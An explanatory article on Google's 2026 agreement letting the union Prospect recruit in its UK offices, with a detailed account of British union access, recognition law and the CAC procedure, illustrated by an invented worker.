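# Google's 2026 agreement to let the union Prospect recruit in its UK offices

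## Union membership, access and recognition in Britain

Prospect is a British trade union for engineers, scientists, technology workers and other specialists. On 2 November 2026 it announced that Google would let it talk to the company's UK staff about joining, in Google's offices and online. Stan (2026) reported the deal the same day in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. A new legal right for unions to enter workplaces had taken effect on 30 October.

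The agreement lets Prospect recruit Google's staff but does not make it their negotiator, a difference that news coverage of such deals tends to blur. When Meta, the owner of Facebook, made a similar deal with Prospect in September, TechRadar published *Meta gives Prospect Union access to UK employees ahead of new deadline* (Collins, 2026) under the web title "Meta is finally letting its UK staff join a union". Meta's staff had never needed the company's permission to join one, and *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta to open up access* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Prospect already had members there.

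### From joining a union to bargaining through one

A workforce goes from having no union to having one negotiate its pay in four steps: a worker joins, the union gains access to the workplace, the employer recognises the union, and the two bargain. Helen, an invented example, does the accounts at a software company in Leeds with 600 staff and no union.

**Membership** is Helen's own decision. Any worker can join a union, even if the employer recognises none, according to Prospect's slides for technology workers (2024). If she pays her subscription by direct debit, her employer is not involved. According to *Joining a trade union*, the government's guidance for workers, an employer may not by law dismiss her, or deny her promotion or training, because she joined or went to union meetings. If she faces a disciplinary charge or raises a grievance, she can bring a union representative to the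 hearing. Prospect also offers its members free legal advice.

Helen's employer does not have to deal with Prospect on anything wider than her own case. If she thinks the whole accounts team is underpaid, Prospect can advise her, but the company can decline to discuss the team's pay with the union. Only 22% of UK employees belonged to a union in 2024, a record low, according to government data cited by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

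An **access** agreement lets a union meet or message an employer's workers, whether or not they are members, so it can reach the colleagues Helen has not persuaded. An organiser might book a meeting room at the Leeds office one Thursday, and the company might email everyone a link to a video call with the union. The organiser can explain what membership costs and offers, and can sign people up during the meeting or call, but nobody has to attend or join.

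The Department for Business and Trade's consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2025) listed the lawful purposes of access under the new right as meeting, supporting, representing, recruiting or organising workers, and facilitating collective bargaining. A union may use its visits to prepare for bargaining or to support it, but the visits do not oblige the employer to bargain. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that a union may not use the right to organise industrial action. An organiser can therefore ask workers what they think of their pay, but the right does not oblige the company to answer a pay claim.

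**Recognition**, under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, means that an employer accepts a union, "to any extent", for the purpose of collective bargaining. It covers a particular group of workers, called the bargaining unit. At Helen's company, the unit might be the 80 people in finance and administration, without the engineers. Helen would be in the unit whether or not she had joined the union, and engineers would be outside it even if they had joined.

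Most recognition is voluntary. If an employer refuses, a union with enough support among the workers can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to order it. An employer may also agree after the union starts this legal process but before the committee imposes a result, which is sometimes called semi-voluntary recognition.

Recognition gives a union rights that an access agreement does not. According to Lewis Silkin, the employer must give a recognised union the information it needs to bargain meaningfully, and must inform and, where appropriate, consult it about collective redundancies and transfers of the business to a new owner. Employees who act as union officials can take reasonable paid time off for their duties. An employer can also recognise a union unintentionally, because the law requires only an arrangement, not a written agreement. Lewis Silkin therefore advised employers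 to be careful when dealing with unions they do not recognise. This advice has some relevance to access talks, because the 1992 Act lists facilities for union officials as a subject of bargaining.

**Collective bargaining** is negotiation between the employer and the recognised union over the whole group's terms of employment. Depending on what the two sides agree, it can cover subjects such as pay, the allocation of work, discipline, hiring and dismissal. Where the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, the union is entitled to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays.

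Recognition does not guarantee Helen a pay rise, because talks can fail. If they succeed, the collective agreement usually binds the union and the employer "in honour only", so neither can sue the other over it, and the union's last resort is industrial action. Its terms can still become legally binding as part of individual contracts. If Helen's contract incorporates the negotiated pay rates and the company underpays her, she can bring a claim herself. The agreement can also cover colleagues who never joined the union.

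The steps need not come in this order. Before October 2026 unions won recognition without any general right of access, and employers have always been free to grant access without being asked. On 12 October 2026, more than two weeks before the new right began, Prospect announced on its page *Union for tech workers* that Nokia's UK staff had voted to recognise it. Access makes recruitment easier, and recruitment makes recognition more likely, but a union can hold weekly meetings for years without being recognised.

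### Prospect and Google

Prospect has more than 160,000 members in fields including defence, energy, agriculture and broadcasting. Its Bectu section represents people in media and entertainment. According to Kelly, roughly 50,000 members work in science and technology, so the union was already established in the sector before it came to Google. Prospect has a branch for technology workers and a charter of demands on workload and job security. It is independent of any political party.

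Prospect negotiates with more than 300 employers and has more than 50 full-time negotiators, or very roughly one for every six employers. About 6,000 members serve as representatives in their own workplaces and do much of the daily work. Prospect therefore needs active members inside a company as well as permission to visit it.

Google has more than 7,000 staff in the UK and a headquarters at King's Cross in London. Stan reported that Prospect hopes to sign up enough of these staff to seek recognition later. Google said the agreement is for "Google UK's employees", in a statement quoted by Kelly (2026) in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*.

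The Communication Workers Union (CWU), which organises at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, counted over 1,000 workers at the laboratory's London offices in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. In May 2026, the CWU and another union, Unite, wrote to ask for recognition on behalf of DeepMind's UK employees. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the letter had gone to Google UK, and that neither Google UK nor DeepMind had a recognised union at that point. Google said on 20 May that it had rejected the request but had offered talks through a conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). Prospect was not one of the unions that wrote to Google in May, and its agreement concerns access rather than recognition.

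### The Central Arbitration Committee and Acas

The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), one of two public bodies with different roles in disputes of this kind, is an independent tribunal that makes decisions for England, Scotland and Wales. According to its guide for unions and employers, *Statutory Recognition*, recognition claims make up the vast majority of its work. The Employment Rights Act 2025 gave it a second large task, which is to settle the terms of access when a union and an employer cannot agree and to hear complaints when one side breaks a statutory access agreement.

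A panel of three hears each case: the chair or a deputy chair of the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), one member who has represented employers, and one who has represented workers. The Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) explains that this balance is meant to let both sides accept the panel's decisions as impartial. The business secretary appoints the CAC's members but cannot direct how they decide.

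Acas, the state-funded Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service, helps employers and unions settle recognition disputes. Its conciliators can help the two sides identify the bargaining unit, check how many workers in it belong to the union, run a ballot and draft the agreement. Acas counted 109 collective disputes in 2024/25 in which recognition was an issue, 21% of those its conciliators handled. If conciliation fails, the union can take its claim to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC).

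Acas and the CAC have separate roles, but Acas supplies the CAC's staff and offices, and the CAC has no direct funding from the department. Acas does not pass on to the CAC what an employer or union tells it in confidence, so either side can suggest a compromise without damaging its case before the tribunal.

### The law before and after 30 October 2026

Until that date, unions had no general right to enter a workplace. The Department for Business and Trade said they relied on voluntary arrangements with employers or on existing members in the workplace. An organiser could meet Helen in a café, and Helen could talk to her colleagues. If the company refused to let the organiser into the building, the organiser had no legal way to compel it.

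The one exception was that separate rules gave a union access to workers during a statutory recognition case. In its guide to the access reforms, Lewis Silkin (2026) described the entitlement as a 30-minute meeting every ten working days. But a union could bring such a case only once it had a minimum level of membership in the group it wanted to represent. This was circular in a workplace like Helen's, because the union needed access to find those members. An employer could therefore refuse access and hope that the question of recognition would never come up.

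The Employment Rights Act 2025 gave independent unions, which are officially certified as free of employer control, a right to request access to workers in person and digitally. If the employer does not agree, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) can impose access. A union does not have to show that it has members in the workplace, but the employer and its associated companies must together have at least 21 workers. The right applies in Great Britain but not in Northern Ireland, which makes its own employment law.

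The Act also eased the older access rules for recognition cases. Access now starts when the CAC receives the union's application, and meetings can last 45 minutes and take place every five working days. Lewis Silkin expected these rules to matter less, because a union that applies for recognition will probably have used the general right already. The government's *Factsheet* on the Act also lists a duty on employers to tell workers that they may join a union.

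### Statutory and voluntary access agreements

An access agreement can now take two legal forms. One is a statutory access agreement, made through the Act's procedure. The union makes a formal request, and either the two sides agree terms and notify the CAC, or the CAC imposes terms. The CAC can enforce a statutory agreement, ultimately with fines, even if the employer accepted the union's request at once.

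A union and employer make a voluntary access agreement outside the statutory procedure, and the CAC cannot fine anyone for breaking it. Ministers said during the consultation that they wanted such arrangements to continue wherever possible. Meta's agreement with Prospect was voluntary, according to Telecompaper's *Meta reaches voluntary access agreement with UK trade union*. Meta signed it in September, before the statutory procedure opened.

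The law firm Lewis Silkin recommended that companies which already recognise a union consider a voluntary access agreement with it, because this removes the risk of financial penalties. A statutory agreement carries that risk but offers some protection against rival unions. If a second union asks for access to the same workers, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) may reasonably refuse because the first already has a statutory agreement, a ground that a voluntary access agreement alone does not provide.

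Helen might not be able to tell whether her company had signed a statutory or a voluntary agreement, because the organiser would use the same meeting room and the company would send round the same emails under either. If the company began cancelling the meetings, the union could complain to the CAC under a statutory agreement. Under a voluntary one, it would have to persuade the company to change its mind or start again with a formal request under the Act.

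## What Google and Prospect agreed

Google has agreed to let Prospect contact its UK staff in person and online, hold sessions in its offices, and approach people who do not belong to a union. Google named only Prospect in its statement, so the statement does not give the CWU or Unite access to the offices.

### The terms

Kelly quoted Prospect as saying it could now connect with Google workers "both physically and digitally". "Physically" fairly clearly means that organisers can come into the building and talk to people. "Digitally" could mean a video call that staff choose to join, a page on the company's internal website or an email to everyone, which would reach very different numbers of people.

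The sessions will be about the benefits of union membership. Kelly and Stan both gave the King's Cross headquarters as an example of where Prospect can hold them, which implies that Prospect can use other offices too. Telecompaper's *Google signs worker access agreement with UK union Prospect* reports that the agreement extends to Google workers "across the UK".

The permission to approach non-members matters most for recruitment. Telecompaper linked it to new rights that let unions communicate with non-union workers "for the first time". This is an overstatement, because unions could already do so outside the building or with the employer's consent.

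Neither Stan nor Kelly reported any terms on negotiation. Prospect hopes that recognition will later give it a say over pay, flexible working and Google's use of AI.

### How each side described the deal

Mike Clancy, Prospect's general secretary, called the agreement "a powerful signal of intent". He said it showed that the union could negotiate successfully with even the biggest global technology companies, and described it as a sign of continued union momentum across the UK industry.

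Google said it had set up "a structured access agreement" in order "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation". It said the agreement built on its work with internal employee representative groups and would preserve "the respectful, direct dialogue our culture is built on". By "direct" dialogue, employers usually mean talking to staff without a union in between. Google presented the deal as an addition to its existing arrangements and did not suggest that it expected to bargain with Prospect.

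Both accounts can be true. Prospect did reach an agreement with Google, but it did so when a refusal could have led to a case before the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). The deal is rather weak evidence for Clancy's wider claim, because Google had little to gain by refusing access. Recognition would commit the company to much more, and Google turned down the CWU and Unite when they asked for it in May. If Google recognised Prospect voluntarily, that would be much stronger evidence for Clancy's claim.

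### Which staff the agreement covers

Google said the agreement was for "Google UK's employees". Stan put the company's UK workforce at more than 7,000, but did not say whether that figure includes Google DeepMind or whether the agreement covers everyone counted. If the figure includes the AI laboratory's staff and the agreement does not, Prospect has gained access to only part of that workforce.

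Subtracting DeepMind's London workers from the 7,000 would leave roughly 5,800 to 6,000 people. The CWU counted over 1,000 workers at DeepMind's London offices in May, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number at 1,200 in December. The result is only an estimate because the counts come from different months and the DeepMind figures cover only London.

It is unclear from Google's statement whether the agreement covers DeepMind. "Google UK" could mean everyone who works for Google in the country, or only the British business apart from DeepMind. A DeepMind spokesperson seemed to use the narrower sense in May, when telling Fortune that neither Google UK nor DeepMind had a recognised union. Google may also have wanted to keep DeepMind separate while the CWU and Unite sought recognition there. It is therefore plausible that the agreement excludes DeepMind, but Google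 did not announce an exclusion in its statement, and Clancy did not mention DeepMind in the remarks that Stan quoted.

If the agreement excludes DeepMind, researchers there can still join Prospect, as any worker can, but Prospect could not rely on the agreement to hold a session for DeepMind staff.

Google owns YouTube, so "Google UK's employees" probably includes the YouTube staff whom Google employs in Britain, although the company did not mention them.

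It is less clear whether the agreement covers contractors. Google referred to "employees" and Prospect to "Google workers". In British employment law, "worker" is the broader term and includes some people who work for a company without being its employees. But a security guard at King's Cross who works for an outside firm might not count as either Google's worker or its employee. The two sides may have chosen different words for the press, so the wording doesn't reliably show whether contractors are covered.

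### What the public does not know

The table checks Stan's report and the two sides' quoted statements for details that matter in judging the deal, including how often Prospect can visit, how it can reach staff online, how long the arrangement lasts and whether anyone can enforce it.

| Detail | What Stan reported or the two sides said |
|---|---|
| Text of the agreement | Summaries only |
| Places | Google's UK offices, including King's Cross |
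| Frequency and length of visits | No figures |
| Online contact | Allowed, with no mention of company email |
| Duration | No end date or review date |
| Staff covered | "Google UK's employees", with no number |
| Legal form | "Structured", with no mention of statutory or voluntary |
| Prospect's current members at Google | No figure |

The frequency of visits could matter more than the right to visit. If each session held 50 people and nobody attended twice, Prospect would need 140 sessions to meet 7,000 staff. That would take less than three years at one session a week and more than eleven years at one a month. In practice many people would never come, and keen ones would tell their colleagues, but weekly visits would still help the union far more than an annual visit.

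Email could make up for infrequent visits. Prospect's guide for workplace representatives advises them to make sure the employer lets them contact all staff by internal email. It also recommends the union's own bulk mail tool as a way around employers' restrictions, partly because members and non-members worry about security. But that tool is of limited use for reaching strangers, because Prospect first has to get their addresses. One message through Google's own system could reach every employee the agreement covers.

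The length of the agreement matters because staff leave and others join. With six months of access, Prospect could run one recruitment drive, whereas an open-ended agreement would let it return as Google hired new staff.

The agreement's legal form is unclear. Google could have answered a formal request from Prospect, or signed a voluntary agreement that made a request unnecessary. *Trade union access rights*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the new system still emphasises voluntary agreements where possible, but that a union need not try for one before making a statutory request. Google's phrase "to comply" and the title of Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* might suggest a statutory access agreement, but Google might reasonably describe either course as compliance.

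The date does not show whether Google and Prospect made the agreement under the new statutory procedure. The new right of access began on a Friday and Prospect announced the deal the following Monday, so the two sides had probably settled the main terms beforehand, but they could still have used the procedure once it opened. Whether Prospect could complain to the Central Arbitration Committee if Google began cancelling sessions would depend on whether they did.

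The legislation doesn't show what the missing terms are either. Unions using the new right must give at least two working days' notice of most visits, according to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), but a voluntary agreement could set a different period. It could also differ from the model terms, the standard conditions that the CAC treats as reasonable.

### The earlier agreement with Meta

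Prospect had reached a similar deal with Meta about six weeks earlier. Kelly reported on 21 September that Meta had agreed to give the union access to some 5,000 staff across the UK. Prospect could tell them about its work and the benefits of membership, and recruit them. The deal was the union's first formal agreement with Meta and Meta's first access agreement with any union in the UK, according to Telecompaper.

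The scope of the Meta deal is clearer. Collins described access to all of Meta's UK employees, whereas it is uncertain whether Google's agreement includes DeepMind. If Google's headcount includes DeepMind but its agreement does not, the agreement covers perhaps 1,000 more people than Meta's, rather than the 2,000 more that the headline figures suggest.

Meta also promised to tell workers about their right to join a union. Google made no such promise in its statement, but this may make little difference to its staff because the Employment Rights Act places a similar duty on employers generally.

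Google and Meta gave similar explanations. A Meta spokesperson said that employees who wanted to find out about membership now had "a straightforward way to do so". Meta's industrial relations team, the spokesperson said, already worked with employee representative groups in several markets and was approaching Prospect in the same way. Both companies treated the union as another group representing staff, and neither mentioned collective bargaining. Only Google gave compliance with the law as its reason.

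Meta's agreement was voluntary and came before the statutory procedure opened, but the law may still have influenced it. Meta said its discussions with Prospect had begun earlier in 2026, by which time Parliament had passed the Act. The law firm Littler described the new right, in *UK Government Publishes Details of Trade Union Rights of Access to Workplaces*, as a way for unions to get into workplaces that had not been unionised before. Meta could see that Prospect would soon be able to request access with the CAC's backing. By agreeing in September, it could settle the terms before then.

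## How a union obtains access under the new law

Section 59 of the Employment Rights Act 2025 amends the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 to add a procedure for obtaining a statutory access agreement. The section leaves many details to ministers, including how long the employer has to answer a union's request.

Ministers supplied those details in two sets of Regulations. Both Houses of Parliament approved the main set on 14 October 2026, 16 days before it took effect, according to UK Parliament's *Trade Unions (Right to Access Workplaces) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026). A statutory code of practice, the access Code, explains how to apply the rules. The Code imposes no legal duties, but the CAC must take it into account where relevant, according to the employment law blog Global Workplace Insider (2026). The government has promised to review the framework within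 six months of its start, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson (2026), so some of the rules may change in 2027.

In its *Trade Union Statutory Access to Workplaces Final Impact Assessment* (2026), the Department for Business and Trade explained that it had rejected voluntary guidance alone because unions would have had no way to enforce access when an employer refused. It also rejected a system without a deadline for the employer's reply, because employers could then have left requests unresolved.

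### Making the request

Only an independent union can use the procedure. Helen and her colleagues in Leeds cannot make a request themselves, but they can ask a union to make one. The union does not need an invitation from anyone who works there.

A statutory request must be in writing and state that the union is making it under section 70ZB of the 1992 Act, according to *The new trade union access right* by the law firm Forsters. An ordinary email asking to visit therefore does not start the statutory time limits.

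The Regulations also prescribe what else the union must tell the employer. The law firm Hill Dickinson, in *New trade union workplace access rights from October 2026* (2026), listed the main items:

- the purpose of the access, such as recruiting workers or supporting collective bargaining
- the workers the union wants to reach, and the workplaces it wants to visit
- whether it wants physical access, digital access or both, and why
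- how often it wants access, and how much notice it will give
- the facilities it needs, such as a private room
- the official responsible, and details of the union's certificate of independence.

Suppose Prospect wanted to recruit at Helen's company. It might ask to meet all 600 staff once a week in a meeting room at the Leeds office, and ask the company to email them invitations to a video call. If it also wanted to visit an office in York, it would have to explain why its request covered both workplaces.

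The CAC publishes a standard form, but a union does not have to use it. Under the Code, the two sides should work together to correct minor errors, so an employer would probably gain little by objecting to a wrong job title or a missing phone number.

The union should email the request to the person or department with authority to grant access. The law firm Hill Dickinson pointed out that a union new to the company may not know who that is, and that employers do not have to publish the information. The employer's time to respond starts when the request arrives, whoever receives it. If the email sits in a general inbox for a week, the employer loses a third of that time before anyone in charge sees it.

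### The employer's reply and the negotiation

The employer has 15 working days to respond, up from the five that ministers originally proposed. Acas objected that such a short limit risked "easily missed deadlines" and would cut off reasoned discussion before the two sides had built a relationship. Make UK, which represents manufacturers, called the longer period welcome news for employers.

It was less clear how strict the limit would be, and the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, asked for clearer guidance while the Code was still a draft. The draft encouraged unions to avoid times when they knew staff would be away, but the CIPD doubted that a union with no presence in a company would know when those were. Forsters' guide explains that the union and employer can agree to extend the period.

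In its reply, the employer can accept all or part of the request, or reject it, and should give reasons for anything it rejects. Helen's company might agree to the video call but object to weekly visits. It would then have 25 working days to negotiate with Prospect. Under the Code, both sides should negotiate in good faith and work from a single draft agreement, which they amend as the talks progress.

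If the employer does not reply within the 15 days, it loses this chance to negotiate, and the union can apply to the CAC immediately. The employer cannot apply then, but either side can if they negotiate and fail to agree.

If the talks succeed, the agreement becomes statutory only once the two sides have put the terms in writing before the negotiation period ends and jointly notified the CAC. This seems to leave a gap in the Act. If the company signed the terms but refused to join in notifying the CAC, Prospect would have no statutory agreement to enforce. It might not be able to ask the CAC to impose one either, because that route is for cases where the two sides have not agreed terms in writing. Prospect could avoid this by having the company sign the notification at the same time as the agreement.

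If the union and the employer are close to agreement when time runs out, they can agree to extend the talks. Once they settle the terms, the union sends them to the employer as a repeat request for it to accept. If only one side wants more time, the CAC can allow it or decide the terms itself.

### A request made on 2 November 2026

Suppose Prospect sent its request to Helen's company on 2 November 2026, the day it announced the Google agreement, and the company replied on the last day allowed. The table shows the resulting deadlines in England and Wales.

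| Step | Working day | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Company receives the request | 1 | Monday 2 November 2026 |
| Last day for the company to respond | 15 | Friday 20 November 2026 |
| Negotiation period ends | 39 or 40 | Thursday 24 or Tuesday 29 December 2026 |
| Last day to apply to the CAC | 55 | Wednesday 20 January 2027 |
| Last day to apply if the CAC extends the limit by 15 days | 70 | Wednesday 10 February 2027 |

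Working days exclude weekends, Good Friday, Christmas Day and bank holidays. Three weekdays therefore don't count: Christmas Day, New Year's Day and Monday 28 December, the substitute holiday for Boxing Day. Scotland also has bank holidays on 30 November and 4 January in this period, which could move the 55th working day to 22 January.

The negotiation period could end on 24 or 29 December, depending on how the days are counted. Under the Act, each period begins "with the day on which" the request or response is given, so the day of the request is day 1. If the day of the company's reply is also the first day of negotiation, the 25th day is 24 December. Hill Dickinson starts the 25 days on the day after the reply, which gives 29 December. That reading fits the overall 55-day limit better, because 15 days to respond, 25 to negotiate and 15 to apply add up to 55 only if the periods do not overlap.

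The two readings differ by one working day, which is five calendar days because of Christmas. Prospect could avoid any argument by treating the negotiation as open until 29 December and applying to the CAC between 30 December and 20 January.

The first meeting can take place much sooner if the company accepts the union's request. If it accepted on 3 November, and Prospect gave five working days' notice, the organiser could be in the Leeds office on 10 November. If the company took all the time it was allowed and then refused, Prospect could apply to the CAC on 30 December. Even if the CAC ruled that same day, which is very unlikely, the notice period would delay the first visit until 7 January.

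If the company ignored the request, Prospect could apply to the CAC on 23 November, more than five weeks sooner than if the company replied on the last day and used the full negotiation period.

### How the CAC decides

The CAC normally hears cases in panels of three, but its chair can give a less complex access request to a single member. This is more likely if the union has asked for the model terms. The CAC can ask either side for information and must, as far as practicable, hear anyone else with a proper interest in the case. It must give written reasons, and the losing side can appeal to the Employment Appeal Tribunal on a question of law.

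Its decision must be consistent with five access principles in the Act:

- Union officials should be able to visit the workplace or contact workers in any way that does not "unreasonably interfere" with the business.
- The employer should do what it reasonably can to help them.
- The fact that a union can contact workers online is not enough by itself to justify refusing visits.
- The fact that a union can visit is not enough by itself to justify refusing online contact.
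- The CAC should refuse access entirely only where this is reasonable in all the circumstances.

The word "unreasonably" matters because nearly any meeting interferes with work a little. Helen's company might object to a meeting on the last day of the month, when the finance team closes the accounts. That would be a good reason to move the meeting to another day, but not to refuse every meeting. The company also could not keep the organiser out of the building just by offering to send an email.

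If the CAC grants access, it must specify the terms, including any help the employer has to give. The law then treats the union and the employer as having made an access agreement on those terms "and no others". An employer that negotiates can ask for details that suit its business, but the CAC may impose terms that neither side would have chosen.

Lewis Silkin described these principles as a presumption in favour of access and thought employers would find it very difficult to block a request altogether. Hill Dickinson gave similar advice and suggested that employers try to "soften" the terms during negotiation. Gilchrist, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, called the final Code "a pro-access framework".

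The wording of the Act supports these views, but they are still predictions. When Hill Dickinson published its guide on 3 November, the right had been in force for only three working days. No employer's deadline to reply had passed, so the CAC could not have decided a case.

### Why the union's membership does not matter

According to Lewis Silkin, the CAC cannot take into account how many workers belong to the union or support it. A union with no members at Helen's company therefore has the same right to ask for access as one with 200.

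An employer may have to make room for a union even if its staff have shown no interest in it. The employer might reasonably complain about this, but workers who have never met a union's organisers have had little chance to show interest, and nobody has to attend the meetings. The Department for Business and Trade cited evidence of unmet demand for unions in workplaces without one, but expected progress to be gradual because unions have limited money and staff for recruitment.

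Ministers chose not to include a membership test in the Regulations. Under the Act, they can set grounds for refusing access based on, among other things, how many of the employer's workers belong to the union. A future government could therefore introduce a membership test without a new Act.

### When the CAC must or may refuse

The CAC must refuse a request if the employer and its associated companies have fewer than 21 workers in total. A studio with 12 workers is therefore exempt if it has no associated companies, but not if it belongs to a group with 600 workers.

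The department chose this threshold partly to match the one for statutory recognition. Employers below it make up around 90% of all employers in Great Britain but employ only around 20% of workers. The department estimated that only 8% of employers with 10 to 19 workers had any union members. It rejected a threshold of 250 workers because that would have excluded about 42% of the workforce.

The government plans to make an exception in 2027 for adult social care and school support staff, which will let unions use the right at smaller employers in those sectors too. National bodies will negotiate these workers' pay and conditions.

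The CAC must also refuse access that would harm national security or the prevention or detection of crime. Lewis Silkin explained that a defence company or police contractor would still have to offer less disruptive forms of access, such as meetings in a room that ordinary visitors already use, meetings away from the sensitive site, or online contact.

According to Hill Dickinson, the CAC must also refuse a request that seeks entry to a private home, gives less than five working days' notice of the first visit, or proposes access for more than two years. A union can avoid the last two grounds for refusal by drafting its request properly.

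The CAC has more discretion over other grounds for refusal. It may refuse access that would endanger anyone's health and safety, but the Code says this should happen only in exceptional circumstances. Dangerous machinery in a factory, for example, would not be reason enough if the union could meet workers in the canteen. The CAC may also refuse a request that would require the employer to use excessive resources, such as by putting up a building or installing a new IT system.

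### When another union is already there

A union that asks for access may find that another union has arrived first. Under the Regulations, it is reasonable for the CAC to refuse the newcomer access to workers in any of three situations:

- The employer already recognises an independent union for the same workers.
- An independent union already has a statutory access agreement covering them.
- An independent union has a live request for recognition covering them.

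The government introduced this rule because it accepted that rival unions could destabilise workplaces with established industrial relations. An employer can still admit both unions. If it objects, the newcomer has to show why it should have access anyway, according to Lewis Silkin.

According to Hill Dickinson's guide, an employer can have grounds to refuse a union access if it recognises another union for "one or more" of the workers concerned. If Helen's company recognised one union for the 80 people in finance and administration, it could have grounds to refuse another union's request for access to all 600 staff. The second union could avoid this difficulty by limiting its request to the other 520.

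The rule gives employers a reason to choose which union they deal with first. Lewis Silkin advised employers worried about a particular union to consider recognising "another, more moderate union" or making a statutory access agreement with one. The firm said this would not completely block a more militant union but thought it would significantly reduce the risk. Dixon, another lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, suggested that employers could set up "sweetheart" access agreements with the unions they preferred. In April, before the Code was final, the law firm Bevan Brittan (2026) suggested that dealing early with one union could shape an employer's response to others.

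Workers risk having their employer choose between unions for them. If the company signed with a union that it expected to cause little trouble, staff could still join a more assertive one, but that union's organisers might not get into the building. Its best argument for access would be that the staff wanted it. If Lewis Silkin is right that the CAC cannot consider support for a union, even a petition signed by half the workforce might make no difference.

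The tactic has limits. The favoured union must be independent, so a company cannot use a staff association it controls. The union must also agree to the arrangement, and it may prove less moderate than the employer hoped once it has access. An access agreement that the CAC imposes can last no more than two years, so the protection is temporary. Even so, two years is a long time in a recruitment campaign, and the rule could matter at Google if more than one union wants access to the same staff.

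### Choosing between a voluntary and a statutory agreement

A union can use the formal procedure from the start, or hold it in reserve while it talks to the employer informally.

Walker Morris' *The new trade union right to access workplaces* notes that a voluntary agreement avoids the risk of fines for an employer and involves less paperwork, because the two sides do not lodge it with the CAC. Forsters also regarded it as more flexible, since the parties can renegotiate at any point, whereas a statutory agreement runs for a fixed period. The parties can also change a statutory agreement whenever they both want to, though, as long as they put the change in writing and notify the CAC.

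An employer that wants a voluntary agreement can end up with a statutory one once a formal request arrives. This happens if it accepts the request, or if it agrees terms in the negotiation and notifies the CAC. Hill Dickinson warned that this "may come as a shock" to employers who assumed that an agreement they had entered willingly would not be legally binding.

An employer might prefer a statutory agreement mainly because it protects against rival unions. The union that signs first may want the same protection, so both sides may have a reason to use the procedure even when they could easily have agreed without it.

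A union's choice depends mostly on how far it trusts the employer. The right to complain to the CAC is worth having if managers are likely to cancel meetings or delay emails, but a union that has good relations with the employer might get better terms voluntarily, such as access with no end date.

A union with a voluntary agreement can still make a statutory request later, which gives the employer some reason to keep to the agreement. But the statutory procedure takes time. If Helen's company had signed a voluntary agreement with Prospect and abandoned it on 2 November, it could have used the response and negotiation periods to keep the dispute from reaching the CAC until the end of December.

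## How access works in practice and how it is enforced

The Regulations contain a short list of model terms, which the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) must treat as reasonable when it decides a union's request for access. A union and an employer can agree something different, but Lewis Silkin expected the model terms to influence market practice strongly, because a union that asks for no more than these is likely to get them:

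- The union can have access, in person or online, up to once a week.
- It must give at least five working days' notice of the first occasion and two of each later one, and specify whether access will be physical or digital.
- The employer must make existing meeting spaces and communication channels available, as far as is reasonable.
- The employer must protect the privacy of direct communication between workers and the union, as far as reasonably possible.
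- Visiting officials must follow the employer's reasonable instructions, such as showing identification or completing a safety induction.

The access Code gives guidance on some matters that the model terms leave out, such as whether staff receive their pay while they attend.

### A weekly visit to an office

Suppose Helen's company in Leeds has a statutory access agreement with Prospect on the model terms, starting on Monday 1 February 2027. This example does not describe Google's terms. The company's 600 staff work partly from home, enter the office with security badges, and use its email and video-call systems.

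If Prospect gives notice on Tuesday 2 February, its organiser can hold the first meeting on Tuesday 9 February. For later Tuesdays, notice on the Friday before is enough.

Attendance in a hybrid office depends heavily on the day. If 350 people come in on a typical Tuesday and 60 on a typical Friday, the company should not offer only Fridays, because according to HSF Kramer, access should not take place when the employer knows that a significant number of workers cannot attend. The company could reasonably ask Prospect to avoid the Tuesday of a big product release, because the Code also recommends times that minimise disruption.

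Google should offer Prospect the kind of space it uses to talk to its own staff. If it holds all-staff meetings in the canteen, Prospect should be able to use it too. The Code also encourages employers to fit access around events that bring many workers together, such as inductions and training courses. An induction would suit Prospect because new staff might otherwise be at home when the organiser visits.

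Helen should receive full pay for a meeting in working hours. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs wrote in *Employment Rights Act (ERA) 2025* (2026) that the Code does not address pay, but HSF Kramer, Lewis Silkin and Trowers & Hamlins all reported that it provides for full pay, so Squire Patton Boggs was probably mistaken. The company does not have to pay Helen's train fare if she comes in just for the meeting.

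The Code sets no fixed length for a meeting, only a reasonable time for effective communication. The separate rules for recognition cases allow 45 minutes, which might serve as a guide. Lewis Silkin pointed out that the Code does not settle whether an employer can let only part of a team attend at once. For example, an employer with six people on its customer support desk could release three one week and three the next. The CAC might well accept this, because everyone could attend and somebody would still answer the phones.

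Managers should attend union meetings only if the union invites them. An earlier draft of the Code said unions should invite them unless this would be unreasonable. The change makes sense because staff may not want to discuss their workload in front of the manager who sets it. A team leader thinking of joining Prospect can ask for an invitation or speak to the organiser separately.

Harman, Chronias and Meyer (2026) explained in *Government responds to consultations on key industrial relations changes under the ERA* that weekly access means a visit or meeting that workers covered by the agreement have the opportunity to engage with. If a Prospect official accompanies Helen to a disciplinary hearing, that does not count as the week's access. The position of the 250 people who are not in the office on Tuesday is less clear. Prospect could argue that they have had no opportunity to engage and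 ask for a video call on Thursday, and the company could reply that the model terms allow one occasion a week. A video link from the meeting room is probably the simplest solution.

Few unions could use the right to weekly access at every employer. If Prospect visited 50 employers a week, each of its 50 or so full-time negotiators would have to make about one visit a week on top of their bargaining work. Lewis Silkin noted that workplace representatives count as union officials under these rules, so active members inside a company can run the meetings, but a union with no members there has to send somebody.

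### Messages and online meetings

Digital access mostly means that the employer passes on the union's messages and helps set up online meetings. Prospect writes the message, and the company sends it by email, through its messaging system or as an intranet article. The company does not give Prospect a list of addresses, because the Act does not authorise disclosing personal data without the person's consent. If a worker agrees to share their address, Prospect can write to them directly, generally from its own system. The access agreement does not govern those messages.

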